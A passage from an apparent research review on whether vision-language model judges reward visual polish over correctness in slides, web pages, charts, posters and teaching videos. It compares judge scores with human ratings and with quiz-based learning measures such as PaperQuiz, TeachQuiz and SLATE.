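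Visual emphasis added to the effect. In a separate test with 12 judges, the researchers drew a red box around the object that the answer named, whether or not the answer was right. The judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers that came with no explanation, 57.5% of those with a plain justification and 50.3% of those with a justification and a box. Boxes also raised the scores some judges gave in the retouched-picture experiment by Hwang and colleagues.

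Another part of the study tested whether judges could be misled about things they knew. The judges themselves answered 93.2% of 70 easy questions correctly. They rejected 84% of wrong answers to those questions when the answers had no explanation, and 77% when they had a persuasive one. This drop is smaller than on the harder questions, which suggests that a judge's own knowledge gives it some protection.

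Explanations made some judges more lenient, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers with them in the main test. Luna became more lenient on a separate set of images. On average, explanations affected the open-source judges much more than the commercial ones, so the leniency may become less of a problem as models improve.

The researchers also tested five changes to the prompt on ten judges. Telling the judge to be conservative worked best, raising the rejection rate for wrong answers by a quarter from its level with persuasive explanations. Having the judge answer the question first raised it by 13%. The results depended heavily on the model. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points and lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1.0.

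### Penalties too small to change the ranking

A judge can notice an error but take off so few points that it still ranks the wrong artifact first. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) planted one error in each of seven copies of a finished project on earthquakes. Seven model graders had given the undamaged version 95% on average. The mark fell substantially only when the project presented randomly generated numbers as US Geological Survey data, and not when a headline misstated the project's main finding.

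The experiment recorded only marks, so it can't show whether the graders missed the other errors or saw them and considered them minor. Some were minor, such as a broken reference to a table. The projects were also written reports and code, with almost no visual design. But if a false main finding barely lowers a project's mark, a modest advantage elsewhere is enough for that project to outrank one with a correct finding.

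This can happen even when every measurement is accurate. *WebRISE* reports three scores for web pages: the share of required interactions that work, the share of requirements met, and visual quality. For convenience it also averages them. Here are two models' results on pages built from text descriptions:

| Model | Interactions that work | Requirements met | Visual quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
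| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.8 | 50.9 | 68.3 | 56.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 44.6 | 47.3 | 83.1 | 58.3 |

Claude's pages work better, but Kimi's look better and have the higher weighted average. Function has two-thirds of the weight, so one point of visual quality offsets half a point of function. Kimi's 14.8-point lead in visual quality would therefore offset a 7.4-point deficit in function, and Kimi trails by only about 4 points. *WebRISE* bases its main conclusions on the separate scores, which avoids this problem.

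ConfArena's overall score for slide decks also combines several measures, averaging six rankings with equal weight: false or unsupported claims, figure errors, design, use of figures, narrative errors and coverage of the paper. Kimi Slides had 1.48 false or unsupported claims per slide and PPTAgent had 0.98, yet Kimi scored higher overall, at 0.58 to 0.42. Design was only part of the reason, as Kimi's decks also covered 91% of each paper's key points and PPTAgent's only 61%. Many people would therefore agree with the ranking, but it would be wrong for a developer who mainly wanted to avoid false claims.

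None of these studies compares a polished, wrong artifact with a plain, correct one. Nobody seems to have published such a crossed-pair experiment on slides, web pages or videos, so there is no direct measurement of how often judges favour polish over accuracy. A test on slides could combine the method of Vats and colleagues, who falsify numbers without changing the design, with that of *VLM-SlideEval*, which changes fonts and colours without changing the words. Applying both to the same decks would produce polished and plain versions of both the correct and the falsified content, as long as the restyled slides stayed legible.

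## How closely model judges agree with human raters

Reported agreement between model judges and people ranges from barely better than chance to correlations of almost 0.9. The meaning of each figure depends on which quality people were rating, because a judge with a strong polish bias could agree closely with people who rated only how an artifact looks.

### Web pages

Li and colleagues took their 654 pairs of web pages from a public dataset in which users had requested a page, compared versions by two models and voted, but they didn't rely on those votes. Two experts tried out the pages in 100 of the pairs and gave their own verdicts, which matched the original votes on only 53.0% of pairs, or 77.4% excluding ties. The experts matched each other on 65.0%, or 91.3% excluding ties, so they mostly disagreed about when to call a tie. Each original vote came from a single user applying their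 own criteria. Some users may have picked the prettier page, although the data can't show how many.

Once the experts had a written rubric for each request, they agreed with each other on 92.0% of pairs, including ties. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics for the full benchmark. A rubric contains about 30 yes-or-no tests on average. About half of them (15.6) concern static elements such as layout, 10.6 concern how the page behaves, and 3.6 concern the core of the request. GPT-4.1's 70.3% agreement with the experts and the 84.6% for human judges are both for verdicts that combine design with function.

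A judge can get much of that agreement without knowing whether the page works. Always picking the second page would match the experts on 42% of pairs. Five VLMs that received only a screenshot of each page reached 59% to 62%, and adding the code raised their agreement by 4 to 11 points. A screenshot can reveal missing features as well as poor design, so looks don't explain all of the increase from 42%. Still, 60% agreement on this benchmark is weak evidence that a judge has checked whether the pages work.

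Li and colleagues also analysed the judges' errors and found that some judges were too literal. One requirement was a row of stars for rating a "Demonstration", and the page labelled the row "Presentation". People accepted this as equivalent, but the model judges rejected it.

Judges also had trouble telling whether a feature worked. On 502 separate checks, GPT-4.1 read the code and passed 90% of the working features, but 28% of the features it passed didn't work. For an agent that operated the pages in a browser, that error rate was lower, at 18%, but the agent missed 30% of the working features, often because it failed to carry out the test. Each method was right on 75.1% of the checks. Combining them raised agreement with the experts' preferences by only a little over one percentage point.

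GPT-4.1's mistake is similar to passing a neatly typeset formula with a missing 2, since the code looked relevant but did the wrong thing. But Li and colleagues measured only one bias, a preference for one position, so we don't know how many of the judges' disagreements with experts come from polish. Their rubrics test static design and behaviour separately, so one could pick out the pairs where the better-looking page worked less well and calculate agreement on those alone.

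### Slides

*PPTArena* tests how well AI agents edit PowerPoint decks. In a blind study, 25 experts rated the results on a 10% sample of the benchmark, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of the two model judges.

| Measure | Instruction following | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation (of the scores) | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Spearman correlation (of the ranks) | 0.65 | 0.80 |
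| Kendall correlation (of the order of pairs) | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Examples where most of five repeated runs agreed | 78% | 95% |

These correlations are strong, but they are higher for looks than for whether the agent made the requested edits. *VLM-SlideEval* found a similar gap when it compared models with one another.

The instruction-following judge receives no images, so the slides' appearance can't directly affect its scores. Its 0.72 is therefore better evidence that it evaluates content than the same figure would be from a judge that received images of the slides.

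The researchers also tried giving a single judge everything at once. It averaged 4.26 out of 5 for visual quality, compared with 2.40 from the separate visual judge. For instruction following it averaged 2.31, almost the same as the 2.36 from the judge that was given no images. We would expect a strong halo from good looks to raise the instruction score too, so this is some evidence against a large halo in this setting, although it only compares averages.

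The paper calls the single judge too lenient about looks, but the experts gave the benchmark's own editing agent an average of 3.81 for visual quality on their sample, which is closer to 4.26 than to 2.40. The sample was much smaller than the full benchmark, so this doesn't settle which judge was right. Still, a high correlation isn't enough if a developer plans to accept every deck that scores above, say, 4, because a judge can rank decks correctly and still score all of them too high or too low.

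### Charts and graphic design

*VisJudge-Bench* has human ratings of 3,090 charts and dashboards on six qualities. Three crowd workers scored each one from 1 to 5, and three experts reviewed the results. GPT-5's scores differed from the human ones as follows:

| Quality | Average error, in points | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the data | 0.862 | 0.255 |
| Readability | 0.781 | 0.439 |
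| Usefulness for finding insights | 0.778 | 0.382 |
| Design style | 0.649 | 0.463 |
| Composition | 0.699 | 0.276 |
| Colour | 0.682 | 0.295 |

GPT-5 did worst on fidelity by both measures. All twelve general-purpose models had a larger error on fidelity than on any of the three aesthetic qualities, with an average of 1.01 points for fidelity and 0.76 for aesthetics. These errors don't support the paper's description of fidelity as relatively strong across models. The correlations are less clear-cut. Averaged over the twelve models, they are 0.30 for fidelity and between 0.18 and 0.41 for the aesthetic qualities.

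On dashboards, GPT-5's fidelity scores had essentially no correlation with people's (−0.013). A dashboard combines several charts in one image, as many slides and posters do, so the figures for single charts may overstate how closely model judges agree with people on such slides and posters.

Even perfect agreement with human raters on fidelity would not show that a judge can spot wrong numbers. The charts came from the web, usually without their source data, so the raters looked for visible distortions such as a cut-off axis. A tidy bar chart of invented sales figures could get full marks from both people and judges. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the human ratings, which cut its fidelity error from 1.171 to 0.661, well below GPT-5's. Its ratings moved closer to the human ones, but it couldn't learn to check figures this way because the raters hadn't checked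 them.

Model judges have done poorly on graphic design, even though appearance is much of what people want to measure there. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to compare posters, flyers, logos and similar work from four image generators. Five designers judged each of nine criteria, some about craft, such as colour harmony, and others about following the brief, such as whether the requested text appeared and was spelled correctly. Six open-weight VLMs (models that anyone can download) agreed with the designers' majority on 50.9% to 53.9% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

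Much of the problem was position bias. When the researchers swapped the two images, the VLMs chose the same position again in 44% to 87% of pairs, and each of these pairs counted as half right. On the remaining pairs, the VLMs agreed with the designers 55% to 66% of the time. The study didn't test any of the leading commercial models as judges, and those models may do better.

The designers didn't agree with one another very much either. Zhu and colleagues give 74.1% as the ceiling for a single designer, which is the average share of the five designers who sided with the majority. But that share includes each designer's own vote, and five people tossing coins would get about 69% on it. The published vote splits allow a fairer calculation:

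- 17.3% of pairs were unanimous. Any one designer matched the other four.
- 36.1% split four to one. A randomly chosen designer matched the majority of the others 80% of the time.
- 46.6% split three to two. Counting a tie among the others as half right, a designer matched them 30% of the time.

Together these come to about 60%. The judges were therefore roughly 6 to 9 points below a typical designer, rather than more than 20.

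The designers agreed most about whether the requested text was right (average Kendall correlation of 0.22) and least about colour harmony (0.10). People seem to agree more easily on something they can check against a brief.

LAION-Aesthetic-V2, which scores how attractive an image is without reading the brief, agreed with the designers on only 41.1% of pairs when the designers judged whether the requested text was right. In this set, the image it scored as more attractive was usually the one with worse text. Because there were only four generators, a single one that made attractive images with garbled words could explain the result. Even so, appearance was misleading here, and a judge that relied on it would have made the same mistake.

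### Science demonstrations

Judges have done much better when they had specific points to check. In *InteractScience*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to build interactive science demonstrations that run in a browser, such as a block on an inclined plane. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored screenshots of these against a reference image, using a checklist of items such as displayed values, labels and the scientific concept. Experts also scored 30 of the outputs, and the researchers varied what the judge received.

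| What the judge received | Spearman correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Screenshot, reference image and checklist | 0.88 |
| Screenshot and checklist | 0.82 |
| Screenshot only | 0.74 |
| Screenshot and reference image | 0.38 |
| Code only | 0.14 |

A reference image without a checklist made the judge much worse than having only the screenshot. Chen and colleagues suggest that the judge then relied on overall resemblance and favoured outputs that looked plausible but got the science wrong, which would be very close to polish bias. A developer who gives a judge a reference slide deck should therefore probably also list what has to match, or the judge may reward decks for copying the reference's style.

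One output, a demonstration of a damped spring, had a convincing layout but an incorrectly drawn spring. Software that measures image similarity gave it 83 out of 100, while the judge with the checklist gave it 32.

The researchers also inspected 200 of the judge's decisions by hand and found that fewer than 5% were wrong. Its mistakes included misreading values on an axis, and a judge that misreads in this way might also miss an error in a formula. It also sometimes treated a different colour or line thickness as a scientific error, which could lower the accuracy score of a plain, correct lesson.

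This is the strongest result for agreement about content in this group of studies, but it comes from only 30 outputs and applies only to what a screenshot can show. A separate set of scripts clicked the buttons, moved the sliders and checked whether the page responded as specified. Across four models, the correlation between passing these tests and the judge's score for the same problem was only 0.06 to 0.31. A demonstration can show the right picture and still have a slider that does nothing, and agreeing closely with experts about the picture doesn't help the judge detect that.

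### Teaching videos

Lee, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Video Models Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners in Education?*, had 18 doctoral-level experts score AI-generated teaching videos, with two experts for each subject area. Five video generators each attempted 215 prompts. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o scored most of the same videos from eight frames each. Across 850 videos, the correlation between the experts' scores and the judges' was 0.39, but it varied a great deal by quality:

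| What they rated | Videos | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject content | 302 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Use of multimedia teaching principles | 65 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Teaching functions, such as demonstration | 175 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Suitability for a format, such as a tutorial | 208 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Current rather than outdated knowledge | 65 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Suitability for the age group | 35 | 0.70 | 0.32 |

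The judges agreed fairly well with experts about how a video taught, but hardly at all about whether its content was right. The paper states at one point that agreement was stronger on content, but these figures show the opposite. Lee and colleagues attribute the low figure to items with a single correct answer, on which the judges' scores were nearly all-or-nothing. Those items make up only 16 of the 61 content prompts, so they may not fully explain it. The judges also received no sound, and the eight frames they saw could easily miss a label that appeared briefly.

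The judges were also more generous. For one generator, Wan 2.2, the experts' average score for content was almost zero on a scale from 0 to 1, while the judges' was 0.33. The experts scored from 1 to 5 and the judges from 1 to 10, so converting the scales might account for part of that gap. The gap could also reflect a polish effect, in which judges give smooth footage credit for content that isn't there, or general leniency. These two explanations can't be separated because nobody varied the footage while keeping the content the same.

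Despite this, the judges' and experts' overall totals put the same two generators on top and the same one last. About a quarter of each total comes from scores that are the same in both, such as whether a generator refuses harmful requests, and this helps the rankings match. A developer who saw only the two rankings would have no reason to suspect that the judges were so unreliable on content.

The human scores also have weaknesses. All 18 experts co-authored the paper, although they didn't know which generator had made each video. The correlation between the two experts' scores was 0.55 to 0.80 within subjects and 0.40 for prompts that didn't belong to a subject. Still, disagreement between experts probably doesn't explain a correlation as low as 0.07 on its own.

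A smaller study had a more favourable result. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built a judge from three AI agents. One watches the video and reports on its content, another scores factual accuracy and coverage from that written report, and the third plays the part of the intended student. Twelve experts scored twelve videos on ten criteria. On a 5-point scale, the judge's scores differed from the experts' consensus by 0.85 points on average, compared with 0.87 for the median expert. The experts had an advantage in this comparison because each expert's own scores helped to form the consensus.

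The judge was least accurate on the criteria that depended on what was on the screen: visual design, how well the visuals explained the topic, and factual accuracy. Each criterion had at most twelve scores, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it is similar to the one in the larger study. A judge's average over ten criteria can look as good as an expert's even when factual accuracy, the criterion that matters most for catching a wrong formula, is among its weakest.

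Dong and colleagues also report a much smaller error of 0.55 points against their final reference scores. But the person who set those scores had read the judge's comments, so the scores weren't independent of the judge. The comparison with the experts' original ratings is fairer because the experts gave those ratings before seeing any of the judge's output.

In a second round, the experts reviewed the judge's scores, some of which the researchers had secretly changed by at least two points. Given one changed score and one unchanged score, there was a 77% chance that the experts' agreement ratings would rank the unchanged one higher. The experts didn't accept every score, but they missed enough of the changes to make reviewed scores look more accurate than they are. This affects any developer who asks people to review a judge's scores instead of rating the artifacts from scratch.

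### Why close agreement can hide polish bias

Suppose a developer tests a judge on 100 pairs of lessons, and in 90 of them the better-looking lesson is also the more accurate one. In the other ten, the better-looking lesson is less accurate. A judge that considers only polish will agree with careful experts on 90% of the pairs, which is a higher rate than any judge reached in the studies of web pages or graphic design.

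If the human raters are less careful and pick the polished but wrong lesson in six of the ten crossed pairs, the polish-only judge agrees with them on 96 pairs, while a judge that always picks the more accurate lesson agrees on 94. The developer would choose the biased judge, and might then use it to select from thousands of drafts, where it would favour polished lessons even when they were wrong.

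We don't know how often human raters would judge AI-made lessons by their appearance. The psychological experiments on production quality had mixed results, but many rating studies use people who aren't experts in every topic they see and may rely on appearance instead.

Correlations have the same problem. Stronger generators probably make lessons that are both more accurate and better looking. If accuracy and polish correlate at 0.7 across a test set, a judge that measures only polish, but does so perfectly, will also correlate at 0.7 with perfect ratings of accuracy. That would be higher than every correlation for subject content or fidelity among the general-purpose judges of charts and teaching videos.

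Raters can also miss errors because nobody asked them to look for any, as with the questions about client appeal in *UI-Bench* and staying on topic in *See Before You Code*. A judge could match either set of answers perfectly without checking any facts. More raters wouldn't help, because they would all be answering the same question. High agreement among the raters doesn't help either. A rubric made Li and colleagues' experts far more consistent, but it would have done so even if it gave too little weight to functionality.

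Low agreement with human raters can have causes other than polish bias. The web-page judges were sometimes too literal, the open-weight VLMs in *TASTE* favoured one side of the screen, and the video judges received only eight frames.

Existing data from *VisJudge-Bench* could separate these explanations, because people rated every chart in it for both fidelity and aesthetics. A researcher could take charts with the same human fidelity score and check whether the judge gave the better-looking ones higher fidelity scores. If it did, polish would be a likely cause, although better-looking charts might also differ in ways that the human scores were too coarse to capture. If it didn't, the judge might still share a bias with the human raters, whose fidelity scores may already include a bonus for good looks. Ruling that out would require raters to check the charts' numbers against the source data.

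## Judge scores compared with what readers learn

Testing what readers have learned can reveal a bias that a model judge shares with its human raters. A student who learns the wrong formula from a polished algebra deck will still get wrong answers. Several benchmarks now include such a test, although the students are nearly always AI models.

### Quizzes on posters

*Paper2Poster* (Pang, Lin et al., 2025) tested systems that turn a research paper into a one-page poster. For its PaperQuiz measure, OpenAI's o3 model wrote 100 multiple-choice questions about each of 100 AI papers, half on details the paper states outright and half on its broader ideas. Six VLMs then answered the questions using only an image of the poster.

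A longer poster can answer more questions, so Pang and colleagues also publish a score adjusted for length. They multiply the percentage of correct answers by 1 + 1/max(1, L/W), where L is the length of the poster's text and W is the median length for posters made by the papers' own authors. This doubles the score of any poster at or below the median length and multiplies the score of a poster twice that length by 1.5. The adjustment can change which source scores higher. Readers answered 66.1% of the questions correctly from the full papers and 58.2% from posters by PosterAgent, the researchers' own system, but the adjusted scores were 71.5 for the papers and 116.1 for PosterAgent.

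GPT-4o also scored each poster's looks and information from 1 to 5. The study compared the papers themselves, the authors' posters and posters from six generators, and the judge's total scores ranked these eight in the same order as the unadjusted quiz. Images that GPT-4o drew directly were the most likely to fool a judge, because they looked appealing at first glance but had garbled text up close. But the judge gave them 1.05 out of 5 for clarity, the lowest mark of all.

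The quiz was less sensitive than the judge on questions about broader ideas, where readers scored 60.4% with the garbled posters and 63.4% with the authors' posters. On questions about details, they scored 39.9% and 54.9%, a much wider gap.

PaperQuiz scores don't subtract what a reader could have answered without the poster. The slide generator PPTAgent often left placeholder text or large blanks in its posters. Closed-source models reading these posters got 12% of the detail questions right and open-source models got 40%, so the open-source models were probably guessing or using what they already knew. Pang and colleagues found that a human reader's scores followed a similar pattern to the models', but they tested only one PhD student, on quizzes for five papers.

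### Newer posters, where looks and quiz scores diverge

Results from 2026 are less clear. In *VASP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their own poster generator with six others on the same 100 papers. GPT-5.6 Sol both judged the posters and took the quiz.

| Source of poster | Judged looks (1–5) | Judged information (1–5) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2P | 2.74 | 3.66 | 85.2% |
| VASP with Claude Opus 5 | 3.58 | 3.83 | 78.1% |
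| VASP with GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 3.69 | 70.0% |
| PosterAgent | 2.24 | 3.28 | 69.3% |
| PosterForest | 2.49 | 3.20 | 68.9% |
| PosterGen | 2.80 | 3.48 | 67.7% |
| The papers' authors | 3.05 | 3.20 | 67.6% |
| ResearchStudio | 3.44 | 3.59 | 67.5% |
| PosterMELD | 2.55 | 3.11 | 62.4% |

Across these nine rows, the quiz score has a Spearman correlation of 0.15 with judge scores for looks and 0.72 with judge scores for information. Wang and colleagues don't rank P2P against the others because it makes pages of unlimited height with a great deal of text. Without P2P, the correlations are 0.29 and 0.67. A developer who wants posters that convey a paper's content should look at the information score by itself, though nine rows are too few to say how much more closely it tracks the quiz score.

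The judge's information score might still include some halo effect from visual design. ResearchStudio's posters scored 88.1 out of 100 on a separate measure of visual presentation, compared with 46.5 for PosterAgent's, and the judge also rated their information higher. But PosterAgent did slightly better on the quiz, and its posters included about as much of the key information (74.1%, compared with 73.0% for ResearchStudio's). The information score also covers clarity and logical flow, which good design can improve, so we can't tell how much of the difference is bias.

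Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Transient Prompts to Persistent Control*, made a fairer comparison by changing one generator at a time. Their system, PosterVisor, checks and repairs a poster as it builds it. They removed each of four components in turn from the version that makes PowerPoint files, and every removal lowered the judge's total and raised the quiz score. Removing a safeguard that stops small repairs from hiding bigger layout faults had the largest effect, lowering the judge's total from 3.82 to 3.50 and raising the quiz score from 64.5% to 67.3%. The smallest rise in the quiz score was only 0.1 points, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for these results.

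An average judge score can hide a trade-off between looks and information. The judge gave two variants of PosterVisor's web-page version the same average, 3.82, but readers answered 59.8% of the questions correctly from one and 66.8% from the other. The variant with the lower quiz score scored higher on looks, 3.66 compared with 3.38, which offset its lower information score.

People's preferences didn't always match the quiz results either. Li and colleagues asked 15 people with research training in AI to rank posters from several sources, and the group preferred PosterGen's to PosterAgent's. But model readers scored 58.5% on the quiz with PosterGen's posters and 67.1% with PosterAgent's. The model judge gave PosterAgent the higher total, so in this case it matched the quiz result better than the people did.

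### Quizzes on videos

*Code2Video*, by Chen and colleagues, introduces a similar measure called TeachQuiz. The benchmark is built on 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, and the student, Gemini 2.5 Pro, can already answer questions on most of the topics. The researchers couldn't erase knowledge from a closed model, so they prompted it to treat a concept's definitions, formulas and examples as inaccessible, and to answer that it has insufficient evidence whenever a question requires them. The model takes the quiz under these instructions and again after watching the video. The TeachQuiz score is the difference between the two results.

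The same model also judged the videos on the five-part rubric that gives 60 of its 100 points to appearance. Its average scores for 13 kinds of video have a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the TeachQuiz results. But the videos range from blurry clips with corrupted text to professional lectures, and almost any measure of quality would rank those correctly.

The two measures differ more among the six versions of the researchers' own system. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the animation code, the videos had the lowest judged average, 57.4, but a TeachQuiz score of 72.0. The GPT-4o and o4-mini versions had higher judged averages (60.0 and 67.8) but much lower quiz scores (44.0 and 48.5). Explanations written by Gemini may have been easier for the same model to follow.

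Removing the system's database of reference images and icons lowered the GPT-4.1 version's judged average by 11 points and its TeachQuiz score by 30, so a developer who saw only the judged average would have underestimated the damage.

The best evidence that looks and learning are correlated comes from human viewers. Chen and colleagues showed five groups of eight people, mostly middle-school students, a different kind of video each. The groups' ratings of the videos correlated with their quiz scores at 0.971 (p = .0059). These ratings include logic and accuracy, but the published scores for attractiveness alone give a correlation of 0.96. But the better-looking videos also had much better explanations, so the study can't show that improving only the looks would have helped anyone learn.

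The professional videos got the highest ratings, but their viewers scored 78.8 on the quiz, slightly below the 80.3 for viewers of a set of generated videos. The professional videos lasted 17 minutes on average and the generated ones two, and only about a third of viewers finished the professional videos before answering. Gemini scored 97.1 as a student on the same professional videos, because boredom doesn't affect it.

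In a later study that used TeachQuiz, looks and learning also rose together. *ManimCode* (Liang and Liao, 2026) trained a small model to write and revise animation code and used it inside the Code2Video system. The learning gain rose from −2.6 to 27.2 and the judged average from 35.5 to 58.7. However, the system completed 19 of 117 videos before the change and 107 after it. The judged average of 35.5 is possible only if failed videos are excluded, so the two judged averages cover different sets of topics.

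The gain could be −2.6 only if the student had answered some questions correctly before watching. The prompt therefore didn't block all of the student's prior knowledge, which is a weakness of the method.

### Learning from slides: the SLATE benchmark

*SLATE* (September 2026) compares judges' scores with learning in more detail than any of these. It uses lessons made from 90 linguistics olympiad puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language, such as Wik-Mungkan, from examples. For each lesson, ten AI systems each made a slide deck from the same outline.

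The student is Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small VLM. It first answers the puzzle's questions without the slides and gets 23.8% right. It then studies images of the slides and answers the same questions again. The learning gain is the rise in its score. The slides stay in view during the second test, so the gain measures how much they help the student answer, not how much it remembers. The student then answers two questions that apply the rules to new examples in the same pattern (near transfer) and two that require a broader generalisation (far transfer).

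Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored each deck's accuracy and pedagogical design from 1 to 5. All three were also among the ten systems that made the decks. Software calculated a third set of measures, such as the number of slides and how complete the visual aids were.

| System | Judged accuracy | Judged pedagogical design | Visual-aid completeness | Learning gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
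| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.19 | 4.42 | 99% | +5.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 3.33 | 3.95 | 99% | +5.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.77 | 3.91 | 99% | +3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.20 | 4.24 | 99% | +2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.17 | 3.72 | 98% | +1.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.01 | 4.23 | 99% | +0.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 4.01 | 4.13 | 91% | −0.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.05 | 3.60 | 80% | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.11 | 2.02 | 61% | −1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.60 | 2.88 | 79% | −2.5 |

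GPT-5.4's decks scored highest on accuracy but produced only the fourth-largest learning gain. The student did worse after studying decks from four of the systems. Learning gain correlated at 0.72 with judged pedagogical design (p = .019) and at 0.38 with judged accuracy (p = .28). The researchers conclude that how well a deck teaches depends more on instructional design than on accuracy.

### What ten systems can show

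The data don't support a conclusion that strong. With ten systems, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.9 for the first correlation and −0.3 to 0.8 for the second, so the true values could be equal or in the opposite order. Leaving out Qwen3.6-Max raises the correlation for accuracy from 0.38 to 0.64. The researchers call the correlations suggestive rather than conclusive.

An effect of accuracy would also have been harder to detect, because six of the ten systems scored between 4.01 and 4.20 for accuracy, whereas scores for pedagogical design ranged from 2.02 to 4.42. If most of the decks are about equally accurate, accuracy can't explain much of the difference in what readers learn from them.

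Simple counts correlated with learning gain at least as strongly as the judges' scores did. The correlation was 0.89 for visual-aid completeness and 0.83 for the average number of slides. DeepSeek's decks averaged only 3.6 slides, although the outlines asked for at least eight. Some of the apparent benefit of good pedagogy may therefore come from whether a system produced a complete deck.

The paper suggests that complete visuals are necessary for learning, because the only two systems that scored below 80% on visual completeness had negative learning gains. This measure doesn't rate polish, since a complete deck could have clashing colours and an elegant one could lack a table that the student needs. The closest measure of decoration in the data is the number of distinct colours. Its correlation with learning gain is 0.47, slightly higher than that of judged accuracy, but this reflects the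 small sample more than any effect of colour.

The average gains are also small, though gains on individual puzzles ranged from −50 to +68 points. If the standard deviation between puzzles were 15 points, the standard error of a system's average would be about 1.6, and none of the four negative averages would be clearly below zero.

A separate breakdown by difficulty doesn't match the main results. When weighted by the number of lessons, it gives GPT-5.4 an average of −3.1, compared with +2.6 in the main results, and eight of the ten systems have negative averages. The breakdown may average over questions instead of lessons. The order of the systems is similar either way, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the claim that any particular system made the student do worse.

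### Damaging good decks on purpose

The error-injection test in *SLATE* is better evidence about cause and effect. The researchers took ten strong decks and damaged each in four ways. They made one central rule false; removed worked examples and disrupted the teaching order; turned tables and highlighting into plain text; or leaked answers to the test. The table gives average scores on a 10-point scale.

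| Version | Judged accuracy | Judged pedagogy | Visual score | Learning gain | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.5 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| False rule | 4.0 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Damaged teaching | 8.1 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Damaged visuals | 8.2 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| Leaked answers | 7.0 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

The false rule reduced the learning gain slightly more than the damaged teaching did. Accuracy clearly affects how much the student learns, even though the two correlated only weakly across the ten systems.

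The results also suggest that design had little halo effect on accuracy scores in this setting. Damaging the visuals lowered the accuracy score by 0.3 points, while the false rule lowered it by 4.5. In the scoring model from earlier in the report, *h* would be small and *a* would be large. But these judges read the slides' source code alongside a list of the correct rules. A judge that looks at screenshots without such a list might behave differently.

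The table also comes close to the crossed pair that no study has tested directly, because the deck with the false rule still looks good and the deck with damaged visuals is plain but correct. The judges caught the error, scoring the false deck 4.0 on accuracy and the plain one 8.2. But a simple average of accuracy, pedagogy and visuals would still rank the false deck first, by 6.8 to 6.5. The comparison is rough, because software produced the visual score and the damage removed useful tables along with decoration.

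In another control, the researchers kept each deck's structure and design but replaced its content with material about unrelated languages. The student then did worse than it had with no information, so not just any neat-looking deck would have improved its answers.

### Form without depth

Three linguists also rated 29 of the decks, and the judges' scores correlated with theirs at 0.80 for accuracy and 0.69 for pedagogical design. The pattern was reversed for AI-generated teaching videos, where Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with experts about teaching but hardly at all about content. The judges of the decks had the correct rules to check against, which probably explains much of the difference.

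The lowest correlation, 0.51, was for practice exercises. The judges tended to give too much credit to decks that had the parts of a lesson, such as headings, worked examples and exercises, even when those parts did little to help a learner. For example, a judge working through a list of components may count an exercise even if it comes before the rule it practises. This mistake is similar to visual polish bias, because the judge rewards a deck for looking like a good lesson.

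Two well-organised decks lowered the student's test scores. After Gemini 3.1 Pro's colour-coded deck about words for smells in Jahai, the score fell from 72% to 22%. The deck sorted eleven similar-looking verbs into strict categories, then merged some of them on the summary slide without explaining how to tell them apart. After GPT-5.4's deck on Dutch spelling, the score fell from 70% to 40%, but the student then answered every near-transfer question correctly, so it had apparently learned the rules. The researchers suspect that it copied the deck's notation, which splits words into parts, when the test required ordinary spelling.

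### Can a model stand in for a student?

To check the model student, the researchers had 30 linguistics undergraduates study decks from three of the systems, ten students per system. The undergraduates gained an average of 15.6 points with decks from Claude Opus 4.7 and 11.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and lost 2.7 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model student's changes were 5.5, 1.9 and −2.5 points, which rank the systems in the same order.

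*SLATE* reports this as a perfect rank correlation with p < .001. But three items have only six possible orders, so the match would happen by chance one time in six. The researchers had also picked the systems ranked first, fifth and last on the model's test, which are easier to put in order than three systems ranked next to each other. These three systems also rank in the same order on judged accuracy as on judged pedagogy, so the pilot can't show which of the two matters more to people.

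The match didn't extend to far transfer. The undergraduates scored highest with Opus (18.5%) and lowest with Gemini (11.7%), while the model scored highest with Gemini (16.3%) and got 12.2% with each of the others. The gap between the model's score with Gemini and its score with the other decks is about seven questions out of 180, so it may be noise, but these results give no evidence that the model can predict which deck helps people generalise.

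On individual puzzles, human and model gains went in the same direction in 72 of 84 cases. This is stronger evidence than the ranking of three systems, although each human result came from one person.

The results also depend on which model plays the student. The Opus decks raised the scores of three student models by 4 to 5 points and lowered the smallest model's score by 1.4. The main student scored higher with only the puzzle's raw language data (22.9%) than with only the slides (20.4%), and highest with both (28.0%). A person might well find the slides much more useful than a page of untranslated examples, and the undergraduates' larger gains are consistent with this.

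### How learning tests can mislead

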